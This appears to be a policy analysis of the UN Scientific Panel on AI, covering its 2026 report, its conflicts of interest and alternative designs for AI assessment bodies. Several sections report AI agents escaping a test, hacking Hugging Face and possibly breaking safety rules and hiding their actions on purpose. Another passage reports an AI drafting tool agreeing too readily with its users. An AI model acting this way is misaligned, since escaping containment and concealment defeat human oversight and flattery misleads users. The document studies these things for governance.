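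Guterres opened the launch on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Bengio joined by video from Canada and Ressa from an airport in Amsterdam. They took questions from at least ten news organisations. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, led with the warning that there is no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

Several reporters asked what governments should do. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Another, from Agence France-Presse, suggested that the IPCC had spent years describing climate change to little effect. Bengio replied that people distort facts when they mix them with preferences, citing, for example, the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. He said the Global Dialogue was the place to discuss policy.

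The co-chairs struggled to keep to this line. At the same event, Ressa said governments should regulate the machinery of online persuasion instead of policing individual posts, and presented this as the report's strongest directional claim. In the report, the panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That is close to the role the United States thinks the UN should not have. Some readers already attribute policies to the panel. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticises a proposed Global AI Fund, which it treats as the panel's own response to the concentration of AI.

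### What governments asked for

Many governments had told the co-chairs in June what they wanted from the report, and their requests conflicted. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, asked for concrete recommendations on access to technology. China hoped for practical recommendations and wanted the panel to encourage open-source AI and help close the gap between rich and poor countries. India endorsed the bloc's statement but warned the panel against prescribing policy. It also asked for as much attention to AI's benefits as to its dangers.

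Russia wanted a politically neutral text that covered only civilian uses of AI, much as it has asked UNSCEAR to be exclusively scientific. France urged the experts not to be afraid to warn of dangers, while South Korea wanted governance driven by evidence rather than fear. Bengio told them all that the panel would make no recommendations, because recommendations would quickly politicise it.

The report covered part of what developing countries had asked for. It documents how concentrated AI is, with the United States holding 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. It also describes how badly AI serves most languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Yet the panel's web page offers the full report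 only in English and French, with a summary in all six official UN languages.

After publication, China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered the report without criticism and relayed Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This suggests that Beijing was comfortable with the report, though Xinhua's story is not an official response.

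### The first thematic brief

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Ten weeks later, on 21 September, the panel published a brief on what the incident implied about human control of AI. It released an unedited version during High-Level Week, when world leaders gather at the General Assembly, and offered interviews with its members.

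In June Ressa had listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. The panel chose the break-in instead, which showed that it could respond to events. METR had already published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. The panel added to this by connecting the incident with wider research and bringing it to governments' attention.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, gives two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents their own goals and lead them to deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as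 reassuring either.

The press release is less careful in places. It says the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and it repeats a panel member's sentence almost word for word.

The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. At the UN, that phrase usually refers to war and peace, and the panel's mandate excludes military AI. A civilian break-in falls within that mandate, but more conclusions of this kind could give Russia or the United States grounds to say the panel had exceeded its mandate.

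Oweke had pointed out in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The General Assembly did allow for such briefs, and the European Union had asked how the panel would respond to developments between reports. A brief is also easier to correct than an annual report, but people who read an alarming headline during High-Level Week may never see the correction.

### Industry ties and undisclosed interests

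Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke. This is not necessarily a weakness, since engineers from industry made the Montreal Protocol's technology panel more useful, but readers need to know what interests each member has.

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its donors but had not published the amounts they gave, the conditions attached or its members' interests. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from technology. The critics stressed that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They were not hostile to the idea of the panel either, since Dignum had served on the UN body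 that recommended creating it.

The dispute grew in September, four days after the brief came out, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Ressa had described the panel's safeguards to the General Assembly in June. Members keep their disclosures of interests up to date, sign confidentiality arrangements and limit who can attend meetings or see documents. They have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. People from the UN University helped with the drafting and answer to the panel on content.

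Outsiders cannot see the disclosures, so these safeguards reassure only people who already trust the panel. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, according to Tucker and colleagues, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. The critics want the AI panel to publish its declarations and set up such a committee. Setting up the committee would be easy and would answer much of the criticism. The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy only after the scandal of 2009 and 2010, more than twenty years after it was founded. Because the AI panel is so well known, it has faced questions about conflicts of interest within months.

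Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own systems, yet it relies heavily on results from developers and people close to them, including the estimated doubling time for software tasks. Speed is part of the reason, because independent studies take months or years and a panel that wants last month's evidence will often have to get it from developers. The panel could at least mark which findings came from them.

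The same critics ask why the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks get so much more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. The panel may have good reasons for its priorities, but readers can't judge them because it hasn't published its method.

### A definition written in a hurry

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with three earlier ones and argues that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from these definitions.

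| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Does it describe autonomy as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN AI panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The panel instead describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", learning from experience in the form of data. Salvaggio thinks this makes AI sound like a creature that nobody made, which suits companies that don't want to be held responsible for what it does. He overstates how much the wording matters. The OECD had already dropped the human role from its definition of AI in 2023, and the EU still wrote a law that puts duties on developers. As he acknowledges, the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

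Still, a poor definition could do harm for years, because governments copy definitions into laws. The panel had less reason to hurry its definitions than any other part of the report, and it could still consult lawyers and regulators before its first full annual report in 2027.

### Rules still to be written

The AI panel has to write its own procedures, whereas member governments decide the IPCC's. Oweke doubted that this would be easy for 40 scattered experts who mostly meet online and know little about the UN. Britain asked for published procedures in February and asked in June whether the panel would publish its methods. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking how the panel weighs evidence and what counts as consensus.

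Bengio answered some of this when he described the working groups and the final sign-off, but he did not explain how the panel searches for studies, judges their quality or responds to comments. The panel also left wider consultation with outside experts until after the preliminary report. By contrast, the IPCC's authors answered more than 200,000 comments in its last cycle, and even the yearly Safety Report has outside reviewers.

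Four months was too short for a full review of that kind. But a few people could have written a short guide to methods in a few days, so the deadline only partly excuses leaving it out.

### What speed and publicity have bought so far

Speed has made both assessments useful at particular meetings. The Safety Report reached governments before each summit, and the UN panel had a report ready for Geneva and a brief ready for High-Level Week. It is not yet clear that either has changed a government's decision. The US government, which has the most power over leading AI companies, rejects the panel and is acting on its own. In June its Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. UNSCEAR's estimates changed dose limits because ICRP and national regulators were ready to use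 them, but the AI panel has no comparable user in Washington.

Publicity has given the panel an audience that UNSCEAR has never had. It has also attracted critics, who found gaps in the panel's procedures within days. It has not yet brought secure funding, and in June Bengio was asking delegates to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid. Publicity has not visibly reduced political support for the panel. The United States was already opposed, and the other governments that spoke in June were mostly supportive, though they had not yet read the report.

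It is too early to know whether the AI panel will last, because it has existed for little more than a year. UNSCEAR was 47 years old when it had to cancel its session in 2002, and the IPCC was 21 when hackers published the climate emails. The AI panel's first serious test will come when all 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. The General Assembly will then have to fill every seat at once, and any government that dislikes what the panel has written can demand another vote.

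## Can an AI assessment body be both quiet and fast?

An AI assessment body can probably be both quiet and fast, as long as "quiet" means writing for specialists rather than keeping secrets. No international body on AI fully works this way yet. A network of government AI institutes comes closest, but it took about 20 months to finish its first guidance on best practice. Several designs could do better, but all of them would still rely on AI companies for data.

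### Publicity and speed are separate choices

A body's profile depends largely on whom it writes for and how it announces its work, while its speed depends more on its timetable, review process and staff. It can therefore be quiet or prominent, and either fast or slow.

| | Low profile | High profile |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | UNSCEAR | IPCC |
| Fast | The AI institutes' network comes closest | UN AI panel, International AI Safety Report |

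Outside AI, little-known bodies sometimes report quickly. UNEP's International Resource Panel produces some reports in under a year, according to Velasco and colleagues, and few newspapers follow it.

The AI institutes' network dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul, where members discussed how to test AI agents. The network had just completed its guidance for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities. It is not yet an assessment body, because it writes about how to measure AI and not about what AI can do or how dangerous it is.

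The United States belongs to this network although it voted against the UN AI panel's members. The network's low profile may help explain this, but so may its technical subject and the friendly relations among its members. China and Russia are not members, so the network is not a test of whether quiet work keeps rivals together.

### Quick notes beside a slower report

Velasco and colleagues argue that AI needs faster reporting than older panels provide. While governments were still negotiating over the panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a detailed timetable in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They suggested four working groups of 15 to 20 experts, covering capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group would publish a report and then an update six months later, and could issue extra papers on urgent subjects. A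 group could release a preliminary draft as soon as it had approved the text, and a final version after consulting a separate expert committee, which would use the groups' papers to write an annual report.

The same arrangement could support a main report every three or four years on subjects that change less, such as testing methods and the causes of failures. Quick notes would cover new capabilities and incidents.

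The notes could crowd out the main report. If the same few people wrote both, they would usually put an urgent note first. UNSCEAR's short-staffed secretariat had a similar problem in 2025. Readers might also mistake a preliminary draft for the body's settled view. Separate staff would help with the first problem, and an expiry date on every note would help with the second.

### Two bodies instead of one

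Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, drew on an expert workshop to argue that no single body could be quick, rigorous and broad while also winning governments' support. They wanted the UN to run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments would help write reports on AI's benefits and risks over several years. A separate group of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced AI. Governments would not control this group's findings, though they might endorse the questions it set out to answer.

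The scientists would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates. They called a host "robust" if it could keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

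The institutes were new and depended on their governments. The OECD needs consensus among 38 mostly rich members and would probably not include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, often raises money project by project. Whichever host was chosen, the two bodies could share experts and observers. But if the annual report had to wait for the UN's report, it would lose its main advantage.

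The General Assembly chose differently when it created the UN AI panel, so there are now two quick, public reports under the same chair and no slower one that governments help to write. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The American vote against the panel's members fits that warning, but a government that thinks the UN should not assess AI would probably not have preferred a larger UN process. The IPCC's dispute over its timetable also shows how a process that involves governments can stall.

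Pouget and colleagues thought UNSCEAR was a poor model for AI because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 members and avoids economic questions. Their point about stability is convincing for AI's capabilities, but less so for subjects that change more slowly. One body could also stay quiet if the UN report drew the public attention while the specialists wrote for regulators.

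### Voting instead of consensus

Morse and colleagues would also change how governments approve the annual report. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, which would aim for consensus but could approve or amend the text by a two-thirds majority. A government that lost a vote could add a footnote of dissent. If every member voted, blocking the report would take 14 governments, whereas a single government can hold up a sentence at the IPCC.

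This would speed up approval but weaken the scientists. IPCC authors can refuse unsupported changes, but under this plan 27 governments could overrule the experts. If the council's seats matched the UN's membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28, enough to overrule the experts on its own. It might hold fewer in practice, because Morse and colleagues also want seats for the leading AI countries, and its members often disagree with each other.

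A powerful government might also walk out after losing. Consensus is slow partly because it gives every government a reason to stay, and a footnote may not replace that reason. The experts would also still need consensus on their own draft of the annual report, although they would be expected to include every credible position.

### A conference or a network of institutes

Researchers could also organise the assessment themselves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, take this on. Bommasani argues that researchers already produce evidence and the Safety Report summarises it, but nobody runs a process for working out what the field agrees on.

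He suggests some cheap trials. A standing group could work all year and report at the conference. A special track could invite papers that survey experts or try to explain conflicting results. The conference could also hold debates and survey researchers before and after them. An early subject might be which tests of AI are sound, since the EU's AI Act requires developers to use "state of the art" methods and researchers disagree on what those are.

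Bommasani expects colleagues to object that policy is not the conference's job and that researchers disagree too much. He replies that its remit has always grown and that climate scientists also disagreed before the IPCC brought them together. The conference's ties to industry are a bigger problem. He acknowledges that it depends heavily on companies for money, but thinks it can manage this much as it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. Those rules can stop someone from judging a colleague's work, but they help less when a large part of the field works for companies that could lose money because of a finding. Surveys also measure agreement rather than the quality of the evidence, and no government has to act on the result.

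Government institutes have a more direct route to decision-makers, and they could exchange test results in confidence. In their *Mission Statement*, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned joint tests and agreed to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate". In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged them to identify which kinds of information to share. Without such a list, each institute can decide that sharing its most worrying result would not be appropriate.

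A confidential exchange could warn ten governments within days, but the other governments would have to trust conclusions they could not check. The Global Observatory describes a more inclusive option, in which national governments collect most of the data and the UN combines their reports. WHO already monitors epidemic risks this way. This option would be cheap for the UN, but many governments might not send reports, as UNSCEAR has found with its questionnaires.

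### Can AI do the drafting?

A small body could manage both quick notes and long reports more easily if AI did some of the writing. Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, tried this on the disputed question of how stable the system of Atlantic currents that carries heat around the ocean is. Thirteen climate scientists spent five weeks in November and December 2025 working on it with an editor that Google DeepMind had built around its Gemini models.

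Gemini wrote an outline, which eight of the scientists edited. It then expanded the outline into a draft, choosing sources from a collection of about 1,660 papers. The scientists revised the sections in small groups, then Gemini joined the sections together and four scientists checked the whole text. The finished report had about 8,000 words and 67 references. The software recorded 46 hours and 33 minutes of work, or about three and a half hours per person.

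Buck and colleagues compared Gemini's full draft with the final report, sentence by sentence:

- retention = draft sentences whose theme survived ÷ all draft sentences = 123 ÷ 131 = 94 per cent
- intervention = final sentences with no match in the draft ÷ all final sentences = 168 ÷ 288 = 58 per cent

The retention figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a sentence can count as retained even if the scientists changed its claim. Gemini's draft said there was full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and the scientists contradicted it. They also lowered the confidence that humans had caused any weakening from medium to low. The draft left out measurements suggesting that the currents were more stable than researchers had thought. These are serious errors in an assessment, whose main purpose is to report how strong the evidence is.

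Nobody knows exactly how much time the AI saved, because no second group did the same task without it. The participants thought such a report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies that they worked two to four times as fast, but about four of the 13 estimated a speed-up of more than tenfold. The software could not count work done outside it. The scientists who judged the result had also co-written the study with staff of the company that built the tool. Eight considered the report a solid basis that needed only minor polishing. None fully trusted the AI, and eight had noticed it agreeing too readily with its users.

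Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But faster drafting would not shorten UNSCEAR's long waits between approval and publication or settle a dispute between governments. It would help more with a short note that experts have to write in a few days. In an assessment of AI, unlike one of the climate, the companies under review also make the best drafting tools, and a draft that plays down disagreement could favour them without anyone intending it.

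### A serious incident, from one week to one year

Suppose a company's AI agents escape from a test and break into another firm's computers, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A quiet, fast body might have a dozen permanent staff, a list of outside experts who have already declared their interests, and a contact in every government. It could produce three papers.

| | One week | Two months | One year |
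|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Two-page notice | Technical report of about 30 pages | Full assessment of this and similar incidents |
| Contents | Confirmed facts, open questions, signs of a similar attack | Timeline, the company's decisions, possible causes, missing data | Causes, frequency, which safeguards worked, mistakes in the earlier papers |
| Recipients | Governments' contacts, cybersecurity agencies, AI developers | The same readers and regulators, then anyone through the website | General Assembly, standards bodies, the public |
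| Review | Two outside experts; the company gets a day to correct facts | Five outside reviewers, including a known critic; the company may request redactions | Open expert comment with published replies; members record any dissent |

The week would have to start when the body learned of the incident. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's own employees were unaware of the July attack for several days. The notice would therefore leave out causes and motives. It could still be useful, because the agents had exploited a previously unknown software flaw and other organisations would want to know whether they were exposed.

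Two months is a realistic deadline for a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared about six weeks after the attack, with only three people working on it. The UN AI panel's brief followed about four weeks later. But METR's researchers concentrated on the agents, and OpenAI was still investigating the incident itself.

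The two-month report would also need to cover who designed the test, what access they gave the agents, who was supposed to be watching, and what managers did when they found out. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the July incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that inquiries focused on the model's behaviour could supply the company's defence. An assessment body should leave legal blame to the courts, but it can record who made which decision.

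After a year, the experts could compare the case with others. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The models involved would probably be obsolete by then, so the assessment would be most useful on recurring causes and on safeguards that had failed more than once.

The body would not need a press conference for any of this. But reporters would want answers in the first week, and if the experts stayed quiet, other people would provide them, as happened with Chernobyl's death toll.

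### Trust, data and early mistakes

People have good reason to distrust a body that sends its findings to governments and companies in private. The UN AI panel publishes its work, yet *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) still lists opacity among its objections to the panel's first brief.

The body could reduce the problem by keeping fewer secrets for less time. Canada's AI institute argues that evaluators should explain their aims and methods openly and withhold only sensitive details, such as material that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, also recommends tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. In the incident example, the one-week notice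 could become public automatically when the two-month report came out, with a list of anything still withheld and the reason. A notice sent to every government would probably leak anyway, so its writers should assume the public will read it.

An AI assessment body would not persuade everyone by being open about its evidence, as UNSCEAR found in Fukushima. But if it kept its evidence secret, even reasonable people would have cause to reject its conclusions.

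Access to data is a harder problem. METR could investigate the July incident because OpenAI gave it access, and METR discloses that the company requested redactions and commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. A company might share more with a body that avoids headlines, but such a body would also find it harder to complain publicly if the company refused. Once lawsuits seem likely, the company's lawyers have another reason to withhold evidence.

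Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect companies' data and remove commercial secrets before passing it on. Governments could require companies to report and offer them some legal protection for doing so. Both measures would help, but the requirement matters more, because without it an intermediary receives only what companies choose to give it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points to aviation and medicine, where people learned to manage risks partly through incident reporting.

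Early mistakes could also damage the body's reputation. A low profile limits the harm from a factual error because fewer people see it, but it also leaves fewer people to spot it. Version numbers and prompt corrections would deal with most factual errors. The IPCC's glacier mistake did so much damage partly because the panel was slow to admit it.

Errors of interpretation are harder to correct. Tucker and colleagues object to a passage in the UN panel's brief that says agents "willingly" gave up a reward to help their group. They argue that the agents' messages are plausible text, not evidence of intentions, and that talking about motives draws attention away from the company. METR, by contrast, wants investigators to ask what "motives" lead agents to misbehave and how training produced them. The panel said it used such words only as shorthand, and some shorthand is useful for predicting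 what an agent will do next. But a reader who takes "willingly" literally in the first week may not notice a more careful explanation a year later. The early papers should therefore describe what the agents did and quote their messages, but not discuss motives until outside experts have examined the full logs.
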